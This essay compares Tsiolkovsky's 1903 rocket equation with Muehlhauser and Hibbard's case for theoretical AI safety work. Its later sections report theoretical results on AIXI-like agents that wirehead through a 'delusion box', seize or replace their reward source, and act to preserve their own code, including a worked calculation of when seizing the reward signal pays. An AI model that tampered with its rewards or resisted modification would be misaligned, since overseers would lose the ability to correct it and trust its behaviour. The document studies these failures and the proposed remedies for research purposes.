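# Tsiolkovsky's Rocket Equation as a Precedent for Early AI Safety Theory

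## What Muehlhauser and Hibbard argued, and how Tsiolkovsky came into it

In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, calculated that a rocket burning liquid fuel could reach space, 41 years before one did. He used what is now called the rocket equation, which gives a rocket's gain in speed from the speed of its exhaust and the share of its mass that is propellant. Because the equation follows from the ordinary laws of motion, Tsiolkovsky could work out what a large rocket would do long before anyone had the pumps, tanks and alloys to build one.

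More than a century later, some people who study the hazards of artificial intelligence (AI) treat early spaceflight theory as a precedent. Part of their work concerns AI systems that do not exist yet, and a sceptic can fairly ask how anyone could know about those. They can reply that spaceflight theorists were right about space rockets decades before engineers built one. The strength of that reply depends on what the rocket theorists did and how closely theory about AI resembles it.

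Luke Muehlhauser and Bill Hibbard made the comparison in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, a three-page opinion article. It appeared as a Viewpoint in the September 2014 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery. Both men were affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI announced the article to its followers in *New paper* (2014), describing the magazine as the most-read peer-reviewed publication in computer science. The magazine brought the argument to working computer scientists, many of whom had no prior interest in MIRI's concerns.

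### The gap in AI safety engineering

Muehlhauser and Hibbard began by warning that as AI systems become more capable, people will be no more able to monitor the systems' decisions than they can now check all the arithmetic that computers do. Their example was Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose automated trading programs lost $440 million before tax on 1 August 2012. The firm had to raise $400 million quickly to avoid bankruptcy. The programs were tools in human hands, so the case counts against the common view that AI could do little harm because it would only ever be such a tool.

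In 2014, engineers relied mostly on formal methods and testing to make AI systems safe. Formal methods involve proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, and testing involves running the program and watching what it does. Muehlhauser and Hibbard called these methods powerful but said they "lack foresight", because an engineer can apply them only to a particular system that already exists. They thought the newer techniques for verifying autonomous agents had the same limit, because those techniques covered particular systems with specific goals.

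Muehlhauser and Hibbard proposed a third approach, which was to predict the behaviour of broad classes of future agents from their mathematical structure. An agent here is any system that observes its surroundings and acts on them, and its structure is, roughly, the rule by which it turns observations into actions. The article's own example is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act so as to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. If a theorist proves something from the single premise that an agent always picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward, the result holds for every agent that fits the premise, whatever hardware it runs on and whoever builds it. The theorist can prove this years before the first such agent exists, but the result will apply to a real system only if that system fits the premise.

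Muehlhauser and Hibbard drew their premises from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that weighs every computable world and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. They reported, among other results, that some agents of this family would take control of their own reward signal instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

### What exploratory engineering is

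The name for the approach, exploratory engineering, came from K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who brought nanotechnology to public attention with *Engines of Creation* in 1986. Drexler's first subject was spaceflight. *Exploratory Engineering and Solar Sailing*, by the historian Patrick McCray (2015), describes Drexler's 1979 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a design for a solar sail, which is a huge sheet of thin metal film that sunlight would push through space. Drexler studied the best materials, designed a machine for making the film in orbit, worked out how to rig a sail a few kilometres across, and made small pieces of the film in a laboratory, but the sail itself could not yet be built. He came to use the term exploratory engineering for this kind of work, by which he meant "designing things that we can't yet build".

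Muehlhauser and Hibbard cited Drexler's 1991 chapter "Exploring Future Technologies" for the term "exploratory engineering". They also quoted his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), which calls it "theoretical applied science" and has an appendix on its methods. Drexler gave the plainest definition later, in *Radical Abundance* (2013). A passage from the book, extracted in Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes*, defines exploratory engineering as the use of scientific knowledge and engineering methods to explore the potential of future technologies. It gives three rules, which are to explore kinds of systems that current tools can't build, to ask only questions that current science can answer, and to think like an engineer.

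Thinking like an engineer mostly means leaving room for error. If a calculation might be wrong by 10 per cent for reasons nobody understands, a scientist would try to find the cause, while Drexler's engineer would add a 50 per cent margin of safety and continue with the design.

Drexler also described the difference between science and engineering in terms of logic. A universal physical theory is a claim about all systems, so one counterexample refutes it, while a design is a claim that some system would do a certain job, so one working example proves it. An exploratory engineer therefore doesn't need to guess what people will actually build. A crude, heavy, wasteful design is enough if it would work, because any improvement would only strengthen the case. The result is a lower bound on future capability.

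Muehlhauser and Hibbard described exploratory engineering slightly differently, as the study of "the ultimate limits of yet-to-be-engineered devices", which sounds more like a search for upper bounds. That wording suits AIXI, a model of an optimal agent, better than it suits a cautious design with a large safety margin.

These arguments don't predict when a technology will arrive. The computer scientist Nick Szabo (1994) insisted in *Theoretical Applied Science* that their purpose is to show that a technology can happen, not that it will. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar point about Drexler's work on nanotechnology in *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias. Hanson accepted that physical law allows vastly better manufacturing. But technology could grow at its present rate for another few centuries before it reaches the limits, or growth could drop to a tenth of that rate and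 continue for millennia, and both are equally consistent with that conclusion. Hanson's own guess was one to three centuries. He complained that Drexler argued carefully that advanced nanotechnology was possible, but then wrote as if it would arrive suddenly and perhaps soon, without arguing for either. If Hanson was right, it is easy to start treating a possible technology as an imminent one, since even Drexler, who named the method, did so.

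Ordinary engineers design things in order to make them. Drexler noted, in a text that Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) reproduced, that the early stage of their work, called conceptual design, looks much like exploratory engineering on paper. But a manufacturer wants a competitive product, while an exploratory engineer wants knowledge that others can rely on and will give up performance to get it. Szabo thought that people who asked why nanotechnologists were "just talking" had missed this difference and were judging the field as though its goal were to ship a product.

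Szabo also conceded that the field had a poor reputation in many circles because it resembled science fiction. He defended it by pointing out that it excludes wormholes, which depend on physical theory too new to trust. It also excludes a dramatic improvement in long-range weather forecasting, which would require a scientific discovery and not just better engineering.

### The precedents, and the missing name

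Muehlhauser and Hibbard listed several precedents for their proposal. In a 1959 lecture the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that the laws of physics allow someone to write all 24 volumes of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* on the head of a pin; in 2007 Israeli scientists printed the entire Hebrew Bible on a smaller area than that. The scientists of "pre-Sputnik astronautics" studied what physical law implied for spaceflight before the first satellite went up in 1957. In the 1930s Alan Turing described what mechanical computers could and could not do, several years before John von Neumann, Konrad Zuse and others worked out how to build them. Since the 1980s researchers in quantum computing had been finding algorithms and error-correction techniques for machines that, in 2014, no one could yet make. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson used theoretical models to identify the confinement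 problem, which is how to stop a program from leaking the data it handles, and later research in computer security addressed it.

Of these cases, Lampson's is the closest to AI safety, because Lampson asked what could go wrong with a program, while the others asked what a device could do. It is also not always clear that the theory led to the result. Muehlhauser and Hibbard credited work like Feynman's with leading to the US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a large government research programme. But according to Fourmilab's 2013 review of *Radical Abundance*, written by an admirer of Drexler, researchers steered the programme's money towards their existing interests and redefined "nanotechnology" to exclude building things with atomic precision.

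Muehlhauser and Hibbard devoted one full sentence of the article to astronautics. In its second half, they made the historical claim that the early analyses "enabled the later construction and launch of the first spacecraft". They gave no reference for this, and none of their sixteen references is a work on rocketry. Neither the published article nor their own copy, *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (2014), names Tsiolkovsky, mentions 1903 or refers to the rocket equation.

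The name "exploratory engineering" comes from Drexler, whose *Radical Abundance* appeared in May 2013, sixteen months before the article. In a passage that Hanson quotes, Drexler describes exploratory engineering as the study of "the timeless implications of known physical law" and says that Tsiolkovsky used this method a century ago to show that rockets could open a world beyond the Earth. In another passage, quoted on Goodreads, he says that Tsiolkovsky worked with pen and ink and had no use for a lathe or a drill. Drexler adds that Tsiolkovsky developed the rocket equation and showed that liquid fuels would perform best, but did not develop rockets or build liquid-fuel engines.

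Drexler was arguing here for nanotechnology, not AI. If Tsiolkovsky could establish the possibility of spaceflight before the machinery existed, Drexler could do the same for factories that assemble products atom by atom. He had used the rocket example before without naming anyone. In the text that Futurismic reproduced, he describes unnamed engineers of the early twentieth century. They lacked the expertise and the metalworking to build large aerospace vehicles, but they understood the physics of rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of a big aluminium structure reasonably well, so they were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit. In an opinion piece for the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at Oxford University, Drexler likewise credits only "attentive thinkers".

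Muehlhauser and Hibbard's sentence resembles this older, anonymous version. They may or may not have read the passage on Tsiolkovsky; the only works by Drexler in their reference list are those of 1991 and 1992. But the idea was familiar in their circle. By January 2010, the entry *Exploratory Engineering* in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum with close ties to MIRI, defined the term much as Drexler did. A 2026 essay by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses Tsiolkovsky by name as a model case.

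Naming Tsiolkovsky makes the precedent easier to check, because in 1903 he had only theory to work from. "Pre-Sputnik astronautics" covers half a century of work, some of it by people who were also firing rockets, and their success is weak evidence of what theory can do alone.

### What the authors conceded

Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledged that they were pushing the idea "a bit beyond Drexler's original definition". They did not say how, but a comparison with Drexler's rules makes it fairly plain. Drexler asks what a device could do under physical law, while Muehlhauser and Hibbard ask what an agent would do if it fit a given definition. Every rocket must obey the laws of motion, but the builders of a future AI system are free to depart from the definition. Drexler also needs only one design that works, whereas a statement about a broad class of agents has to be true of every member.

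The extension has some support in earlier work. Twenty years before, Szabo had classed theoretical computer science as a special case of theoretical applied science, and as its first major academic form. In computer science, the Turing machine, an abstract definition of a computer, plays the role that physical law plays in other fields. Muehlhauser and Hibbard also followed one of Drexler's restrictions by excluding the original form of AIXI from exploratory engineering, because it is uncomputable, meaning that no computer could ever run it. They relied instead on variants that a computer could run in principle.

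Their other concession weakens the rocket comparison more. They wrote that the models "might not lead to useful designs" in the way that the theories of astronautics and nanoscience had. A rough approximation of AIXI could play Pac-Man and other simple games, but some experts doubted that approximating AIXI was a good way to reach human-level AI. Muehlhauser and Hibbard argued that even if those experts were right, AIXI was still the first model of intelligent behaviour across many domains that was specified completely enough for formal proofs.

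Without the designs, the argument relies more on Lampson's example than on the rocket. In *Nanosystems* Drexler had written that exploratory work can "expose otherwise unexpected rewards from pursuing particular research directions". Muehlhauser and Hibbard quoted the phrase twice, first about exploratory engineering in general and then about AI safety. Their example of such a direction was Daniel Dewey's value learner, a proposed agent that is uncertain about its goal and treats its observations as evidence of what the goal is. The theory can serve this purpose without anyone building AIXI, as long as it points researchers towards a problem that real systems will turn out to have.

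## What Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 and how much it shaped real rockets

Tsiolkovsky's *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903) began with the practical problem of lifting scientific instruments, and later people, above the atmosphere. He had written it five years earlier, while teaching school in Kaluga, a provincial town south of Moscow. His "reaction machine" was a rocket, though one far larger than any that existed.

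Tsiolkovsky considered balloons first. Unmanned balloons had climbed to about 22 kilometres. To carry a kilogram of instruments to 27 kilometres, a small balloon would need a skin five times lighter than cigarette paper. A balloon 58 metres across could reach that height with a thicker skin, but no balloon can leave the atmosphere, because it needs air to hold it up.

Tsiolkovsky considered using a cannon to fire a shell beyond the atmosphere. He imagined one 300 metres long, standing beside the Eiffel Tower. To reach a height of 300 kilometres, the shell would have to leave the muzzle at roughly 2.4 kilometres per second. It would reach that speed in about a quarter of a second, and while it was in the barrel everything inside it would weigh 1,001 times as much as usual. This would kill any passenger and destroy almost any instrument. A rocket avoids the problem because it gains speed over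 minutes, at a rate its builders can choose.

### The equation

Tsiolkovsky then worked out how much speed a rocket could gain, at first leaving out gravity and air resistance. He used four quantities:

- M1 is the mass of the rocket without its propellant, including the hull, the engine, the equipment and the crew.
- M2 is the mass of the propellant at the start.
- V1 is the exhaust velocity, the speed at which burnt propellant leaves the rocket, measured relative to the rocket.
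- V is the speed the rocket has gained when the propellant runs out.

Suppose that at some moment a mass M of propellant is left, so that the whole rocket has a mass of M1 + M. The engine throws a tiny mass dM backwards at speed V1. With no outside force acting, the total momentum (mass times velocity) stays the same, so the rocket must gain as much forward momentum as the exhaust carries away backwards:

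(M1 + M) dV = V1 dM

Dividing both sides by M1 + M gives dV = V1 dM / (M1 + M). The same puff of gas therefore adds more speed late in the flight, when the rocket is lighter. Adding up all the gains, from a full tank to an empty one, gives the rocket equation:

V = V1 ln(1 + M2/M1)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and M2/M1 is the propellant ratio, the mass of propellant divided by the mass of everything else. The result depends only on the exhaust velocity and the propellant ratio, not on the rocket's size or how fast it burns its propellant.

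Because of the logarithm in the equation, the propellant a rocket needs grows exponentially with the speed it must reach. Tsiolkovsky found that a rocket needs five times its own mass in propellant to reach about 10,000 metres per second (m/s). To reach that speed and then brake to a stop, it needs 35 times its own mass, because the first burn must also accelerate the propellant for the second.

### The numbers

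To calculate actual speeds with the equation, Tsiolkovsky needed a value for V1, which he took from chemistry. Burning hydrogen with oxygen to make a kilogram of water releases 3,825 kilocalories. If all that heat became motion in one direction, the water vapour would leave the rocket at about 5,700 m/s. He knew of no other reaction that released as much energy for its weight.

The table gives the speeds that follow from this figure, and the speeds at 4,500 m/s, which is roughly what good hydrogen engines achieve.

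| Propellant ratio | Speed gained at 5,700 m/s | Speed gained at 4,500 m/s | What Tsiolkovsky expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,300 m/s | 1,800 m/s | Flight far beyond the atmosphere |
| 3 | 7,900 m/s | 6,200 m/s | Almost enough to orbit the Earth |
| 6 | 11,100 m/s | 8,800 m/s | Almost enough to leave the Earth for good |
| 193 | 30,000 m/s | 23,700 m/s | The speed of the Earth around the Sun |

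Tsiolkovsky then added gravity to his calculations. A rocket with a propellant ratio of 6 whose engine only just balanced its weight would hover for nearly 19 minutes and then fall. To climb, it has to burn propellant faster. If the engine pushes with ten times the force of gravity, a vertical climb reduces the final speed by a tenth, from 11,100 m/s to 9,990 m/s. A 70-kilogram traveller would weigh 700 kilograms during the climb, so Tsiolkovsky proposed immersing the traveller in fluid. He also found that a slanting climb wastes much less energy than a vertical one, and he judged air resistance to be small.

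Real rockets accelerate more slowly at liftoff and lose more speed on the way up. They need about 9,700 m/s to reach a low orbit, of which about 7,800 m/s is orbital speed. That requires a propellant ratio of about 7.6 at an exhaust velocity of 4,500 m/s, but only 4.5 at Tsiolkovsky's 5,700 m/s.

Tsiolkovsky was therefore too optimistic, mostly because he assumed that practically all the heat would turn into directed motion. An exhaust velocity of 4,500 m/s corresponds to converting about 62 per cent of the heat. He recognised a smaller error himself, calling his energy figure "somewhat exaggerated" because it applied to hydrogen and oxygen as gases, while a rocket would carry them as very cold liquids that must first be warmed and vaporised.

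Drexler's method would call for a safety margin here. Tsiolkovsky was more cautious elsewhere. He treated gravity as constant during the climb and pointed out that this erred on the safe side, since gravity weakens with height. If he had been as careful with the exhaust and counted on only half the heat, he would have used an exhaust velocity of about 4,000 m/s, which real engines exceed. The propellant ratio for 9,700 m/s would then have been about 10, which is discouraging but safe.

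### Why the conclusion survived

Tsiolkovsky's main conclusion, that a liquid-fuelled rocket could reach space, left plenty of room for error. With a propellant ratio of only 0.5 and the lower exhaust velocity, a rocket gains 1,800 m/s, enough to coast to about 170 kilometres, ignoring losses. The first rocket to reach space, a German V-2 fired in 1944, burned alcohol, a weaker fuel than hydrogen, but carried far more propellant than this. According to the Soviet editors of Tsiolkovsky's *Collected Works* (1954), the V-2 lost two-thirds of its mass in about a minute of burning, which means a propellant ratio of about 2.

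His case for reaching orbit was much weaker. At a ratio of 7.6, propellant makes up 88 per cent of the rocket's launch mass, leaving less than 12 per cent for the tanks, engines and cargo. Tsiolkovsky argued that the tanks could be light because the cold liquids would press only weakly on the walls, but he never estimated the tanks' weight. If the tanks and engines weighed 12 per cent as much as the propellant, a single rocket could put about 1 per cent of its launch mass into orbit as cargo, but at slightly over 13 per cent it could carry no cargo.

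Rockets usually get around this by staging, which means dropping the first set of tanks and engines once the tanks are empty so that the remaining propellant doesn't have to push them. On the same 12 per cent assumption, two stages that each provide about half the speed gain can deliver nearly 7 per cent of the launch mass as payload. The Soviet historian Sokolsky (1971) reports that later calculations found that a single-stage chemical rocket could not reach orbital speed at any feasible ratio of propellant to structure.

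Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper describes a single rocket and never mentions stages, but many accounts credit him with proposing staging that year. Wikipedia (2015), for instance, says he used his equation to show that a multistage rocket burning liquid oxygen and hydrogen could reach orbit.

Tsiolkovsky later proposed multistage rockets, which he called "rocket trains". Tsiolkovsky's *Selected Works* (2006) dates "Cosmic Rocket Trains" to 1929, as does the Linda Hall Library, which owns a copy of the original. Sokolsky, who had no motive to play down a national hero's work, puts Tsiolkovsky's multistage proposals between 1926 and 1929, after Goddard's in 1919 and Oberth's in 1923. André Bing, a Belgian, had patented a multistage rocket in 1911, and firework makers had used them long before that, as History of Information's *Tsiolkovsky Begins Modern Spaceflight Theory* points out.

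This matters for the precedent because Drexler's argument needs a design that would work. Tsiolkovsky had the outline of one for reaching space. He also had the right answer for reaching orbit, but the rocket he described would probably not have got there.

### What the paper left open

Tsiolkovsky wrote that he was often limited to guesses and that the problem needed "a thousand times more work than I have done". He aimed to arouse interest by showing that a solution was feasible. He left open what material could line the exhaust tube without melting, though he suggested carbon or tungsten. He didn't deal with how the rocket would heat up as it passed through the air, what paths it would follow in space, or how a crew could live for long without outside oxygen.

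Tsiolkovsky proposed steering with vanes in the exhaust and holding the rocket's direction with spinning discs, and later rocket builders used both methods. He was wrong on other points. He repeated a report that iron becomes dozens of times stronger at the temperature of liquid air. He withdrew the claim in the 1920s after a German engineer corrected him, and explained that he had only passed on what he had read. He also thought hydrogen would be no special trouble to liquefy, but according to Sokolsky, nobody could produce liquid hydrogen in useful quantities during the first quarter of the century. These errors did not damage his main argument, partly because he had named oil and other hydrocarbons as substitutes for hydrogen.

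### Who else had the equation

Tsiolkovsky was not the first to derive the rocket equation. William Moore, a mathematician at the Royal Military Academy in Woolwich, near London, published it in 1810 and expanded on it in an 1813 book. Moore wanted to understand the gunpowder rockets that armies were already firing, and drew no conclusions about space. The formula was in print for some ninety years without anyone concluding from it that spaceflight was possible. Tsiolkovsky used it to ask whether a rocket could reach space, with an exhaust velocity high enough to make that look possible. Sokolsky describes this as joining two groups who had ignored each other, the people who improved rockets and the people who dreamed of space travel.

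Others soon made the same connection without his help. Robert Goddard, an American physicist, derived the equation in 1912, and Hermann Oberth, a German-speaking mathematician from Transylvania, did so around 1920. The necessary physics was widely known by then. The British rocket engineer A. V. Cleaver, quoted in the foreword to Winter (1983), *Prelude to the Space Age*, estimated that about 90 per cent of the science for a Moon flight was known by 1900, while the engineering was not. That three people reached the same result independently is good evidence that it was sound, and makes it unlikely that spaceflight depended on any one of them.

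### How far the paper influenced rocket builders

Hardly anyone outside Russia read Tsiolkovsky early enough for his work to influence rocket development there. The NASA editors who reprinted the 1903 paper in English call its effect on rocket research around the world "minimal", because nobody translated it until much later. Frank Winter, a historian at the Smithsonian Institution, searched the rocket literature and private letters of the 1920s and 1930s and found that Tsiolkovsky's work had no real impact in the West between 1903 and 1923. He also found that Tsiolkovsky's name appears nowhere in the three volumes of Goddard's published papers. One of Tsiolkovsky's Soviet editors counted about 7,500 copies of his writings on rockets printed in thirty years.

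He was neglected at home as well. Siddiqi (2004), in *Deep Impact*, traces the change to October 1923, when the Soviet newspaper *Izvestiia* ran a short item on a new book by Oberth, adding that an American named Goddard planned to send a rocket to the Moon. Tsiolkovsky, who was 66, was bitter to see foreigners praised for what he had published twenty years before. Within weeks he had reprinted the 1903 paper with money from friends. The reprint came out just as a craze for space travel was taking hold in Soviet cities. Much of the excitement was about Goddard's Moon rocket, which did not exist. In October 1924, Moscow's mounted police had to control the crowd outside a lecture on it.

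The rockets that first reached space descend from Oberth's work. His 1923 book, *The Rocket into Interplanetary Space*, went further than Tsiolkovsky's paper. In it, Oberth set out to prove that machines able to leave the atmosphere could be built with the technology of the day, and he worked through their construction. Winter calls it the pivotal work of the movement. The book helped inspire the German Rocket Society, whose members fired small liquid-fuelled rockets around Berlin in the early 1930s. One member was the young Wernher von Braun, who later led the civilian engineers on the German army's V-2. After the war, von Braun and many of his colleagues moved to the United States, where they took a leading part in the space programme.

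Goddard had less influence on that programme than his results deserved. He flew the world's first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926 but kept his methods to himself, and Winter judges that his technical impact was slight.

NASA's *Konstantin E. Tsiolkovskiy*, a short official biography, says his theory "greatly influenced later rocketeers" in Russia and throughout Europe, which is hard to reconcile with the dismissive verdict of NASA's own editors. The biography offers no evidence of his influence in Europe. The Soviet editors of 1954 went further and called him the chief founder of the theory of rocket propulsion, but the Soviet state was keen at the time to claim inventions for Russians.

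The Russian half of the claim is better supported. Winter credits Tsiolkovsky with stimulating the first Russian rocket groups and names Fridrikh Tsander, an engineer from Riga, as his devoted student. Winter says Tsander read the 1903 paper at school in 1902, so at least the date must be wrong. But the connection was real. Siddiqi (2007), in *Making Spaceflight Modern*, found that Tsander wrote to Tsiolkovsky in March 1923, before the newspaper item about Oberth, and became the driving force of the Moscow society for space travel founded the next year. Tsander later developed the basic design of GIRD-X, the first Soviet liquid-fuelled rocket, which flew in November 1933. The group that launched it included Sergei Korolev, who later directed the construction of Sputnik's launcher.

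Korolev wrote an essay on the practical significance of Tsiolkovsky's proposals. Smithsonian magazine's *Russia's Long Love Affair with Space* argues more broadly that the space craze of the 1920s persuaded a generation of young Soviet citizens, including Korolev, that spaceflight was inevitable. Yet when Korolev asked his government in 1958 for permission to send a probe to the Moon, he cited Goddard's imaginary rocket as his precedent. Soviet engineers had also learned a good deal from captured V-2s, so Oberth influenced them too.

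On this record, Tsiolkovsky's influence was mostly Soviet and came mostly after 1923. He contributed more by drawing people into rocketry than by supplying designs. Muehlhauser and Hibbard claim that early analyses "enabled" the first spacecraft, which fits Oberth's book fairly well but hardly fits the 1903 paper. Drexler's use of Tsiolkovsky is easier to defend because it requires only that Tsiolkovsky was right in advance.

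### A hazard that theory did not settle

The rocket equation assumes a steady exhaust. Tsiolkovsky recognized this assumption and wrote of the rocket's speed and safe landing that "everything depends on a reliable explosion regulator". He did not discuss how such a regulator might fail, and the engineers who built the largest American rocket engine had to discover that themselves.

That engine was the F-1. Five of them powered the first stage of the Saturn V, which carried astronauts to the Moon, and each burned about 2.6 tonnes of kerosene and liquid oxygen a second. The trouble was combustion instability. Burning propellant makes small pressure waves that bounce around the combustion chamber. If a wave makes the burning rise and fall in time with it, the burning strengthens the wave, and the pressure swings can wreck the engine within moments.

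*Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) describes how engineers dealt with unstable combustion. Between January 1959 and May 1960, they ran 44 full-scale tests of early injectors, the metal plates that spray fuel and oxygen into the chamber. In 20 of these tests, the engine became unstable on its own, with pressure swings larger than the average chamber pressure, and the face of the injector burned each time. Basic research on the problem was at an early stage, and designers could not use it to predict which injector would be stable.

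In October 1962, after more failures, NASA and its contractor began an all-out effort called Project First. They tried 14 basic patterns of injector holes and 15 arrangements of baffles, which are low walls that divide the injector's face into compartments and break up the waves. To see whether an engine could recover from a disturbance, they set off an explosive charge inside it while it was running. The charge held less than a gram of powder but could briefly double the chamber pressure. With a good injector, the resulting waves died out quickly instead of growing.

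The engine qualified for crewed flight in September 1966, after about 3,200 full-scale tests, some 2,000 of them in Project First. Theory and small-scale experiments helped the engineers choose what to try, but they found out what worked by firing real engines. Nearly thirty years later, Oefelein and Yang still regarded data from full-scale tests as the most reliable guide for designing a new combustion chamber.

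## What the models said about AI agents, and how today's systems compare

The four main results that Muehlhauser and Hibbard reported all start from the definition of AIXI, which real systems need not fit. The value of these results depends on what the theorists derived from that definition, what they had to add to it, and whether systems built quite differently behave the same way.

### How AIXI chooses an action

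AIXI and its world take turns. At each step the agent acts and then receives an observation, which includes a reward between 0 and 1. The record of all actions and observations so far is the history, h. AIXI starts with no other knowledge of its world, so it considers every world that a computer program could produce. Hibbard set out the calculation compactly in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). For an agent that counts all rewards equally up to a fixed horizon, it comes to three lines:

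ξ(h) = the sum of 2^(−|q|) over every program q that reproduces h

V(ha) = the sum, over every possible observation o, of ξ(o | ha) × V(hao)

V(h) = r + the highest V(ha) that any action a offers

The first line gives a weight to each possible world, represented by a program q that outputs the recorded observations when given the recorded actions. The weight is 2^−|q|, where |q| is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves it. Suppose only two programs fit the history, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI gives the shorter program a probability of 80 per cent and the longer one 20 per cent. If the next observation contradicts only the shorter program, AIXI rules it out and gives the longer one a probability of 100 per cent. This is Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs given new evidence.

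The other two lines use these beliefs to choose an action. ha means the history followed by action a, and ξ(o | ha) is the probability that observation o comes next. The value of an action is the average value of the histories that might follow it. The value of a history is the reward just received, r, plus the value of the best next action, and the calculation repeats this way up to the horizon. AIXI takes the action with the highest value.

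No computer could carry out the first line, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell whether a given one will ever produce its next output. Muehlhauser and Hibbard instead used computable variants, which assume the world contains a finite amount of information. They said the results they reported did not need infinite computation.

That claim needs some defence, because Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who produced two of the four results, did not assume that their agents were computable. They wanted agents that were sure to find the best strategy, and only uncomputable ones are. But Hibbard pointed out that their argument about reward works for any way of assigning probabilities to histories. The agent only has to compare two expected rewards, and a computable agent that can do this will reach the same answer. Such an agent would still be hard to build. Hibbard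 conceded that even approximations of AIXI needed too much computing power for use in the real world.

### Agents that take over their own inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave agents like AIXI access to a "delusion box", a device that can rewrite observations before they reach the agent. The agent programs the box as part of each action. Ring and Orseau asked which of four kinds of agent would use the box.

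| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its observations | Yes, it sets the reward to 1 and can still see the world |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, as judged from its observations | Yes, it feeds itself the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, it feeds itself a predictable sequence |
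| Knowledge-seeking | Information about which world it is in | Not consistently, because the box hides the world |

Suppose a reinforcement-learning agent assigns probability P to the box's existence and earns an average reward of r̄ for honest work. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Ignoring it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), generously assuming that honest work earns the maximum reward of 1 if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.7, the threshold is about 0.77.

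Ring and Orseau called most of their results "statements" backed by "arguments", not theorems with proofs. They also assumed the agent had explored enough to be as confident in the box as the argument required. Muehlhauser and Hibbard left out this assumption when they reported that such agents "will wirehead". They also wrote that "some types of agents" resist, although only one of Ring and Orseau's four agents did.

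This calculation assumes that the agent can use the box without effort. As an invented example of the alternative, suppose honest work earns 0.7 per step, while seizing the reward signal earns nothing for five steps and then 1 per step forever. Over n steps (n ≥ 5), honest work earns 0.7n and seizing the signal earns n − 5. Honest work earns more over 16 steps (11.2 versus 11), but seizing the signal earns more over 17 (12 versus 11.9), and the gap keeps growing. An agent that plans 16 or fewer steps ahead would therefore work honestly, while one with the same goal that plans further ahead would seize the signal.

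If an attempt at seizure fails one time in five and leaves the agent with nothing, seizing is worthwhile only at 41 steps or more. If it fails at least three times in ten, seizing is never worthwhile. An overseer could therefore deter such an agent by making seizure unreliable, but only while the overseer can still stop it.

Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can rewrite the agent's program. An agent with a delusion box might then lose its maximum reward if its program were changed. In a simplified case where the only alternative program always does the same useless thing, they argued that the best reinforcement-learning agent acts exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its own code. They suggested that a goal-seeking agent might seek safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. Muehlhauser and Hibbard did not mention this result, though an agent that acts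 to preserve its code is more alarming than one that behaves like a drug addict.

### The proposed remedies

Ring and Orseau's agent tampers with its inputs, while the agent in Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper changes whatever in the world issues the reward. In Muehlhauser and Hibbard's example, an agent that depends on people for rewards will try to replace them with a machine that gives rewards more reliably. This requires no error in the agent's reasoning, because it was designed to maximise reward even though its designers wanted something else.

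Dewey's remedy was the value learner, an agent with a pool of possible utility functions. Each function scores histories by how good they are, and the agent gives each function a probability based on what it has observed. It then uses these probabilities to pick the action with the best average score across the pool. The agent treats rewards as evidence about what people want, so it gains nothing by forging them if it knows they are forged. But the designers must specify in advance what counts as evidence, which brings back much of the original difficulty.

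Another problem, identified in *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015), is that an agent still learning its values may have a motive to influence which values it learns. For instance, if it expects to ask its programmers whether to do something easy or something hard, it may do better by steering them towards the easy answer. Armstrong worked out the conditions under which this happens and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

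Hibbard's remedy was to define utility over the agent's model of the world instead of over its observations. *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence* lists three conditions. The agent must have some advance knowledge of a world that is partly random, it must have a utility function instead of a reward, and that function must refer to its internal model.

The simpler of Hibbard's two worked examples shows why this helps. A switch that the agent can observe directly keeps its setting for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores a point each time it correctly predicts the real switch's setting. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites its own view of the switch, it can only guess, so its average drops to 0.5.

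The randomness is essential because, in a fully predictable world, an agent that had learned the rules would lose nothing by blinding itself. The advance knowledge matters too, because the designers must describe what they care about before the agent learns its model, and the description has to match something in that model. Hibbard's example was a utility of 1 "when John Smith is healthy", which requires the agent to recognise John Smith and health.

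Hibbard acknowledged the limits of this work. He gave two examples rather than a proof about a broad class of agents, and he wrote that no one could guarantee how a real agent would behave, partly because the laws of physics are not settled. The *Communications* article says only that he "showed" the problem can be avoided.

### Memories that someone else can change

AIXI stands outside its world, like someone playing a video game, and nothing in the game can alter the player. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such an agent Alexei and contrasts it with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. Real machines are like Emmy because their memories are physical objects that something else could alter.

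In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring proved that an agent can sometimes detect a false memory by noticing a recorded action that it would never have taken, though a careful forger can avoid such mistakes. They also proved a theorem about an environment that records the agent's second action and then resets the agent's memory to the same state after every unrewarded step. The agent gets a reward of 1 only when it does something different from that second action. A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same memory state, so it repeats the action and gets 0 forever. An agent that chooses between two actions with equal probability gets an average reward of 1/2.

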